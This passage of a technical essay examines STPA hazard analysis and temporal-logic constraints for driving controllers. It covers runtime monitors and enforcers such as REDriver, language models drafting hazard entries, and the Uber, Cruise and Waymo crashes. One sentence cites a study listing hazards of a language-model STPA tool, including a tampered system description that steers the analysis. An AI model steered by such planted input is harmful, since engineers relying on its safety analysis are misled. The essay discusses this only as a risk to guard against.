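Abdulkhaleq notes a limitation of the Stuttgart method: its software translates unsafe control actions into formulas but leaves the scenarios in English, because analysts had no formal way of recording them. Engineers therefore have to translate the scenarios by hand. Thomas's classes supply some of the missing structure.

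This example shows what can happen when every formula holds. Suppose the safe distance is 30 metres and the minimum distance is 2 metres. Two cars travel at 20 m/s, 40 metres apart, and the follower is accelerating at 1 m/s². At time 0, a fault freezes the sensor's reading at 40 metres, and the car ahead starts to brake at 8 m/s².

| Time | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real gap | 40 m | 35.5 m | 22 m | 0.5 m |
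| dist | accDist | accDist | accDist | accDist |
| Command | accelerate | accelerate | accelerate | accelerate |

The car ahead stops after 2.5 seconds, and the follower hits it half a second later at about 23 metres per second (83 km/h). The formulas for UCA1 to UCA5 are all true, because dist never leaves accDist. The formula for the desired control action, which requires accelerating at accDist, is also true, and braking would have violated it.

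Engineers can bring some of these scenarios within reach of the formulas by adding a variable. If the software can detect a sensor fault, the constraint

G(sensorFault → ¬accelerate)

stops the car from accelerating on a bad reading. But the software has to recognise the fault, for example by comparing two sensors. While a car follows another at a constant distance, a frozen reading looks exactly like a correct one.

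Engineers could also write a formula about the sensor, such as G(gap = brakeDist → dist = brakeDist), where gap is the real distance, but they would have to test the sensor to confirm that the formula holds.

A variable missing from the process model causes a different problem, because the table then has no row for some dangerous situations and analysts never judge them. The small cruise control has no variable for the speed of the car ahead. With the safe distance at 60 metres, a car travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stationary lorry 70 metres away is in the context accDist, even though it needs 112.5 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s². An analyst who imagines two cars moving at similar speeds will mark accelerating at accDist as harmless, and the table has no separate row for the stationary lorry.

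### Driving systems learned end to end

Engineers can write formulas about a cruise control because its software has named commands and a variable for the gap to the vehicle ahead. Some newer driving systems have far fewer parts that a formula can refer to. In an end-to-end system, developers either train a single model to turn sensor data directly into driving commands or train several connected modules together.

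*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA to modular driving models, using an automated highway-driving function as its example. It examines the model's modules for perception, for navigation, and for prediction and planning. It also extends the analysis from driving to five stages of the system's life: gathering information, preparing data, training, verification and deployment.

Only three of the 14 sample unsafe control actions concern deployment. The others include developers leaving out scenes of vehicles weaving at motorway ramps, a training process putting fast cruising ahead of safe merging, and a validator missing conflicts between paths in dense traffic.

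These are useful warnings, but most of them cannot become formulas about a drive. Too much emphasis on fast cruising is a property of the training objective, and there is no step in a trace at which somebody sends it as a command. One of the deployment entries fits the pattern better. The system fails to ask the driver to take over after detecting that the car has left the conditions it was built for, which gives

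G(outside intended conditions → ask driver to take over).

Even here, the formula depends on the monitor to set the variable correctly. Kou and colleagues list a monitor that reacts poorly to sudden changes in the surroundings as one possible cause of the failure.

They argue that ordinary STPA would have missed most of the 14 entries, but they did not report an ordinary STPA of the same function, so the claim is untested. An ordinary analysis might find some of the same problems in its fourth step, by asking why the planner chose a bad path and tracing the answer back to the training data.

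Formulas are even harder to write for a single model without modules, which *UniSTPA* does not cover. They could refer only to the sensor data and the final commands, unless separate software supplied variables such as "the planned path crosses another car's path". Kou and colleagues propose monitors of this kind for their modular system, covering the car's motion, perception and planned trajectory. The responses to an alarm range from asking the driver to take over to switching the system off. Formulas could constrain these responses, but they would not cover dangers that the monitors miss.

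### Language models as analysts

Writing the entries takes a lot of work, and several groups have tried using language models for part of it. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's wheel-braking system from the *STPA Handbook* and lists of losses and hazards, then asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Reviewers familiar with STPA judged the results.

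| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

These rates are better than those of two earlier studies that Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite, in which at most about half of the output was correct. But the score for loss scenarios is less impressive than it looks, because the list of hazards included some from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those. One of them is a communication error that keeps a satellite from collecting scientific data, which has nothing to do with aircraft brakes. The reviewers marked all 22 as correct and useful. Without them, only 27 useful scenarios remain.

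Some entries would also be hard to translate. In one, the brake control unit does not engage its automatic mode "when required", which gives no context to substitute for v. Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge that their example is small and that the handbook may have been in the model's training data. They also didn't measure how many dangers the model missed.

*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* measures omissions at an earlier stage of the analysis. Language models extracted components such as sensors and actuators from 100 patents. With a single query, they found 66 per cent of the components, and 57 per cent of what they listed was correct. Combining the answers to four queries raised the share of components found to 92 per cent, but only 17 per cent of the combined list was correct. After further queries in which the models voted on each candidate,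 the list included 81 per cent of the components, and 74 per cent of it was correct.

An ordinary program then combined the components with the types of unsafe control action. It produced 111 cases per document on average, compared with four when the models wrote the list freely. But if a model misses a component, the program omits every case that includes it. If a model finds 81 per cent each of the sensors, controllers and actuators, the program covers only about 53 per cent of their combinations (0.81³).

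The largest test on cars concerns a different kind of hazard analysis, from ISO 26262. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine language models, including GPT-5.5, cases from a collection of 3,000 that safety engineers had analysed for industrial projects. The car produces unintended drive force in every case, but the situation varies.

The models were good at naming the people at risk but much worse at describing how the situation leads to the dangerous event, where the best score was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. With worked examples in the prompt, they misclassified 15 per cent of the cases that needed special safety measures as needing none. This rose to 41 per cent when the prompt also asked them to write out their reasoning. The engineers who reviewed the data agreed on about 90 per cent of the annotations before discussing them.

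According to Wu and colleagues, a major source of error was that the models left out circumstances critical to the scenario. In STPA, the same error would put the wrong context into the formula.

None of these three studies asked a model to write LTL, so their error rates apply to the entries, not the formulas. Once an entry has the fixed form, the Stuttgart or Kiel rules can translate it without a language model. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* suggests turning the models' output into logical statements and checking those with other tools. Such a check could find entries that contradict each other, but not a danger that no entry mentions.

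Using a language model also adds hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a language-model tool that performs STPA. The dangers it lists include unlogged calls to the model and a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

### What STPA's defenders claim

Thomas claims that the structure makes the search systematic and the result less dependent on who does the analysis, but he does not claim that a finished list contains every danger. For each unsafe control action, the analysts have to consider all four classes of scenario and, within each class, look for causes that involve a failed part and causes that don't.

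Thomas's main example is the Mars Polar Lander, which shut down its engines in mid-air. Every part worked as specified, and a safety assessment based on fault trees and failure modes missed the flaw. The software lacked a requirement to keep the engines on unless the sensors were still indicating a landing. Thomas argues that this gap becomes obvious once an analyst has to ask why the computer would cut the engines even though its input correctly shows that the craft is in the air. This is plausible, but the question is easier to think of after the crash.

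Thomas also lists 14 projects in nuclear power, spaceflight, aviation, cars and software, and reports that in every application the new procedure found critical scenarios that people had previously overlooked. This is good evidence that the procedure helps, but Thomas gives no figures for what it still misses.

He suggests that the formal structure could allow proofs of scenario coverage. Such a proof would cover classes of scenarios, not every specific cause within them. For example, it could show that the analysts had considered wrong sensor data, but not that they had thought of mud on the sensor. It would also take the control structure and the contexts as given.

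The other part of the defence is that analysts repeat the work as the design develops. Thomas's procedure begins with broad scenarios and refines them as details become available, and Abdulkhaleq reports that Continental was using the Stuttgart method throughout the development of its automated car. A tool can regenerate the formulas after each change, but repeating the work finds new dangers only if the analysts also revisit the variables. If Continental fitted a sensor that measured the distance to every object, none of the 129 formulas would change until somebody added distance to the process model.

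## What simulators and public roads have shown

Engineers can check formulas before a vehicle drives only if they can model its controller. Some planners are too large to model, and others are neural networks, which have no states or transitions to draw. A program can still check the formulas during the drive, using only the values of v and a at each step. It checks the one trace the vehicle is producing instead of every possible trace.

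### Monitors and enforcers

Engineers call such a program a monitor. For UCA1, which forbids accelerating at brakeDist, the monitor only compares the current gap with the current command. For UCA4, which concerns braking that stops too soon, it must also store whether the controller was decelerating at brakeDist one step earlier.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (dist) | safeDist | brakeDist | brakeDist |
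| Output (command) | none | decelerate | none |
| Decelerating at brakeDist one step earlier? | – | No | Yes |
| Monitor's result | No violation yet | No violation yet | Violation |

The monitor can never report that the formula is true, because the next step might violate it. It reports the violation only after the controller has stopped braking. An enforcer sits between the controller and the actuators, so it can replace a command before the command takes effect. At step 2, it would replace the controller's command with decelerate.

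Like a controller with free inputs, an enforcer has no access to the next input, so it has to apply the stricter versions of the "too early" and "not provided" formulas.

*Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles* (Gleirscher, 2017) describes a monitor that also acts as a safety controller. The hazards it handles can come from analyses such as STPA, and engineers would want to prove, among other properties, that an effective response always exists. In a small example, ten causes of danger, including a sensor fault, an inattentive driver and low fuel, combine into 7,128 states. Considering only the steps that lead directly into a dangerous state reduces the number to 112.

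### How REDriver repairs a plan

Emergency braking is the simplest kind of enforcement. A less drastic method, *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024), changes the trajectory planned by Apollo, an open-source driving system, before Apollo turns it into steering and braking. The rules it enforces are Chinese traffic laws written in signal temporal logic, not constraints from a hazard analysis.

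One of the laws forbids driving through a red light unless the car is turning right. Its main part reads

G((light is red ∧ (stop line < 2 m ∨ junction < 2 m) ∧ ¬turning right) → F[0, 3](speed < 0.5 m/s)).

If the light is red and the car is within 2 metres of the stop line or the junction, the car must almost stop within three seconds. The law is vaguer and gives neither figure.

REDriver calculates a number called robustness to measure how close a plan comes to breaking a rule. If the speed limit is 90 km/h and the plan's top speed is 85, the robustness is 5. A value of zero or less counts as a violation. When a rule joins two conditions with "and", REDriver takes the smaller of their robustness values, and when it joins them with "or", the larger. For "always" it takes the smallest value over time, and for "eventually" the largest.

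REDriver then works in five steps:

1. It combines the planned trajectory with Apollo's predictions about other road users and traffic lights, which gives a trace of the next few seconds.
2. It calculates the robustness of that trace. If the value is below a threshold, it finds the earliest step at which this happens.
3. It calculates how strongly each variable at that step affects the robustness, using smooth approximations of "smaller" and "larger" so that it can take derivatives.
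4. It changes the variable with the strongest effect among those the car controls, such as its speed or position. If the change makes the robustness worse, it halves the change and tries again.
5. A separate module checks commands that are not part of the trajectory, such as those for the fog lights, and corrects them.

In one REDriver example, a car is 44 metres from the stop line, and the light will turn from green to yellow to red. The plan puts the car 8.15 metres before the line after six seconds and 0.75 metres past it after eight, when the light is red. The rule applies only within 2 metres of the line, so the robustness after six seconds is 8.15 − 2 = 6.15. With a threshold of 10, REDriver moves the planned position at six seconds back by 7.7 metres.

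This single repair does not stop the car at the line, because it leaves the planned position at eight seconds unchanged. Apollo keeps producing new plans, however, and REDriver checks each one. The repaired plan is also physically inconsistent, because the car covers only 3.3 metres between the fourth and sixth seconds while the listed speeds are still above 5 metres per second. Sun and colleagues explain that they treat Apollo's planner as a black box, and that keeping the variables consistent would require a physical model, which would amount to rebuilding the planner.

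The units of robustness also differ between rules. A margin of 1 can mean one metre or one metre per second, so the same threshold is strict for some rules and lenient for others.

### What REDriver achieved

Sun and colleagues tested REDriver in simulated situations where Apollo was already known to break the law. Of 14 rules or parts of rules, REDriver enforced seven, which cover traffic lights, lane changes and one of the speed limits. The other seven failed because the simulator did not support them. For example, REDriver switched on the fog lights, but the simulated car did not respond to the command.

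"Enforced" means the car obeyed the rule in more than half of the runs on average. For these seven rules, the share of runs without a violation rose by 30 to 56 percentage points. These gains are for the best of 13 thresholds, chosen after seeing the results, so a threshold fixed in advance would probably have done somewhat worse.

A second experiment used three junctions and the traffic-light law, with 100 runs per setting. The table gives the number of runs in which the car broke that law.

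| Junction | Apollo alone | REDriver, threshold 0 | REDriver, threshold 0.6 | REDriver, threshold 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 60 | 27 | 2 | 19 |
| Single direction | 82 | 74 | 9 | 76 |
| T-junction | 55 | 59 | 45 | 61 |

With a threshold of 0, REDriver waits until the plan contains a violation, which is sometimes too late. With a threshold of 1 or more, it changes many plans that were fine, because the robustness of a good plan is often exactly 1.

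In the first two rows, Apollo's violations consisted of failing to drive on at a green light, so the large drop in their rate does not mean fewer crashes. Obeying this part of the law is still desirable. REDriver made the car less hesitant and, at the double-lined junction, cut the average journey from 71 seconds to about 45.

REDriver helped much less at the T-junction, where traffic was heavy. Apollo sometimes issues a stop command to prevent a crash, and this command rightly overrides the trajectory, so changing the trajectory then has no effect.

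A REDriver check took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and less than 12 at worst, or about 5 per cent of the time Apollo needs to produce a plan. REDriver changed 2.5 to 9 per cent of the plans with thresholds below 1, and 17 to 52 per cent with higher thresholds. The average change in position was less than a metre.

### Enforcement on learned planners

REDriver does not depend on the planner's internal workings, so a neural network could replace the planner if it produced a trajectory with positions and speeds. But REDriver also takes the colour of the traffic light and the predicted paths of other road users from Apollo. An end-to-end network supplies neither, so separate software would have to provide them. Sun and colleagues tested REDriver on only two versions of Apollo.

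*SanDRA*, the 2025 system that translates driving actions into temporal logic, applies the idea to a language model. The model suggests and ranks actions, and a program discards those for which it finds no safe motion that follows the rules. This check does not depend on the model's reasoning, but it does depend on the accuracy of the positions the program receives for the other cars.

### What an enforcer cannot repair

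REDriver assumes accurate sensor data. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian, the pedestrian is missing from the trace, so the robustness is high and the enforcer leaves the plan unchanged. A second enforcer using the same data would also leave it unchanged.

An enforcer can also take the right action too late. In the earlier example, a car travels at 30 metres per second towards a stationary lorry 70 metres away, with brakes that manage 4 m/s². If an enforcer takes over at this point and brakes fully, the car still hits the lorry at √(900 − 2 × 4 × 70), or about 18 metres per second. To avoid the collision, the enforcer would have had to act at least 112.5 metres away. The context that triggers it therefore has to begin while a safe response still exists, which is what Gleirscher wants engineers to prove and what the game described earlier calculates.

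Three cases from American roads show these limits in traffic. The official documents on them contain no temporal logic, so the formulas and verdicts below are an interpretation made after the events and do not describe how Uber, Cruise or Waymo built their software.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road at a point without a crosswalk. A human operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

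The required control action is to brake for a person who will be in the car's path when it arrives:

G(personOnCourse → brake).

In reality the car violated this for about four seconds. Uber later ran the same scene in simulation with newer software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and began to brake more than four seconds before it. The software in the car calculated something quite different:

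| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | In the car's path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | No |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | No |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary | Partly |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Yes |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it never calculated that the pedestrian was walking across the road. It also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

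Whether the car's own data satisfy the formula depends on how personOnCourse is defined. If the variable requires the software to have classified the object as a pedestrian, the formula held until the impact, because the software never did. If it covers any object, the formula failed 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the software had detected an emergency but did not apply the brakes.

Uber had designed it to do this. If avoiding a crash took braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³, the software did nothing for one second. Uber was worried about false alarms, and the pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to act. If braking within the limits still could not prevent the crash after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. Written as a formula, the rule for emergency braking was roughly

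G((objectOnCourse ∧ crash avoidable within the limits) → brake).

The car satisfied this formula throughout the drive, and a model checker would have confirmed it. The formula's second condition excludes exactly the cases where hard braking could still have saved a life by slowing the impact. A context table should reveal this gap because it has a row for an object in the path and a crash the car can no longer avoid. An analyst would then have to decide whether not braking in that case is hazardous.

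With 1.2 seconds left, the car was roughly 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at about 70 km/h. It hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h. The next table gives idealised impact speeds if the car had started braking with 1.2 seconds left.

| Strongest braking | Fastest build-up | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² | 5 m/s³ (Uber's limit at the time) | about 56 km/h |
| 7 m/s² | 20 m/s³ (Uber's limit after the crash) | about 37 km/h |
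| 7 m/s² | Immediate | about 28 km/h |

All three rows satisfy a formula that merely requires the brake command.

The car already had a simple enforcer, Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched it off because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two controllers. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the built-in system would have avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Uber later solved both problems and kept Volvo's system on.

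According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The formulas above apply only to the software, so they don't constrain her. An analyst using STPA would treat her as a second controller, identify her unsafe control actions, and look for ways to keep her attentive.

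### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about six metres. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. There were at least three moments when a temporal-logic constraint might have made a difference.

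| Constraint | On the car's own data | In the real scene |
|---|---|---|
| G(pedestrian crossing the car's lane → ¬accelerate) | Violated | Violated |
| G(pedestrian close ahead in the car's lane → brake) | Uncertain | Violated |
| G(person under the car → ¬accelerate) | Held | Violated |

The robotaxi's first violation, before anyone was hurt, was to speed up from about 9 to 22 km/h with a pedestrian in the crosswalk ahead. She had entered against a "Do Not Walk" signal and took 2.6 seconds to cross the robotaxi's lane. The car was tracking her correctly and sped up because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She was, but oncoming traffic then stopped her in the next lane. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down or otherwise protect a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

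A monitor using only the car's own data could have caught this. NHTSA, the US regulator for vehicle safety, also knew of two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks. It is hard to say whether a slower approach would have prevented the injury, because a car farther back would have faced a different situation.

The second moment came after the other car had struck her. She entered the robotaxi's lane about 6.6 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it reached her, while it was travelling at 30 km/h. Immediate braking would have kept it from hitting her, but the software sent its braking command about half a second after she entered the lane.

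The 0.3-second deadline from the earlier example would have been only just strict enough here. After that delay the car would have had about four metres left and would have needed to brake at more than 8 m/s². But the software recognised her as a pedestrian only intermittently at this point, so a monitor might have had nothing to check. The software did detect an occupied space ahead, which finally triggered the brakes.

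The robotaxi had also calculated paths for the other vehicle and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision 4.8 seconds before its own impact. The software did not consider that two other road users might hit each other. The process model was missing a variable, and no formula about the robotaxi's own lane would have added it.

The dragging began after the car had stopped. Cruise's software chose its response to a collision according to who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car pulled over out of traffic, and in others it stayed where it was. As Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains, the software mistook this impact for one from the side. The rule it followed was therefore something like

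G(side collision → pull over).

The car injured her further by obeying this rule. It moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached about 12 km/h. It stopped again only because a wheel was slipping; otherwise it might have gone on for up to 30 metres. The software also failed to recognise that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, as Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports. A camera showed the pedestrian's legs the whole time, but the software did not classify or track them.

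A constraint with a broader context would have failed on the car's own data:

G((collision ∧ ¬cleared by a remote operator) → ¬accelerate).

The software detected the collision but misclassified its type. Koopman argues that in a situation like this the car should at least have needed permission from the remote staff before moving. Such a rule would leave cars standing in the road after every minor bump until somebody had looked at the video, and San Francisco officials had already complained about Cruise cars blocking traffic and emergency crews. An analyst has to weigh those delays against the rare case of a person under the car.

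Cruise chose to correct the variable instead, recalling the software in 950 vehicles and updating the part that detects collisions. According to Cruise, a car with the update would have stayed where it was. The update fixes the known error, but a car could still pull over if its software misjudges another collision.

### Waymo and school buses, 2025

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. In September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove around its front and away along its other side. The unsafe control action is a stop that ends too soon. If bus means that a school bus is showing these signals and hold is the command to stay stopped, the Kiel formula is

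G((bus ∧ hold) → X(¬hold → ¬bus)).

In the real scene, the car violated the formula when it moved off. Waymo said the bus was partly blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the lights and the sign were not visible from there. If so, the variable bus was false, and the formula held on the car's data. A more cautious analyst could define the context as any stopped school bus, whether or not its signals are visible, but the car would then sometimes wait for a parked bus.

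NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported about twenty similar violations, some of them after Waymo had updated its software, and Waymo filed a recall in December 2025. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. An awkward viewing angle can explain one incident, but it explains twenty less convincingly. A formula would have caught the fault if the software had recognised the signals and driven on anyway, but it would have held every time if the software had failed to recognise them.

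### Why the cases cannot give a rate

All three cases are known because something went wrong, and a fitting formula is easy to write once the timeline is available. An analyst before the Cruise crash would have had to think of a person trapped under the car without a timeline to work from.

The cases also do not show how often such a formula would have mattered. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. According to the lawyers' report that Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator, the San Francisco crash caused the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. If such injuries occur at random at a constant rate, one in five million miles is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from one per 200 million miles to one per 900,000 miles or so. A fleet with an enforcer would have to drive a very long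 way before anyone could tell that it was safer. The 20 road tests of BMW's cruise control and the trials with LEGO robots are far too small for such a comparison.

Crash reports also leave out the harm that enforcing a constraint could cause. A car that brakes for every doubtful object may be hit from behind. Other vehicles hit Uber's test cars from behind in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents recorded in autonomous mode before the Tempe crash, though the NTSB's figures do not show how many of these followed unnecessary braking. When Uber removed the one-second pause, it reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop.

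Recorded drives could answer part of the question. Engineers could run a monitor over every ordinary trip and count how often the formula failed and how often braking would have been unnecessary. These counts would be a fairly good measure of how much a constraint disrupts ordinary driving, but they would miss cases where the recorded data was wrong, unless somebody compared the data with what was actually on the road.
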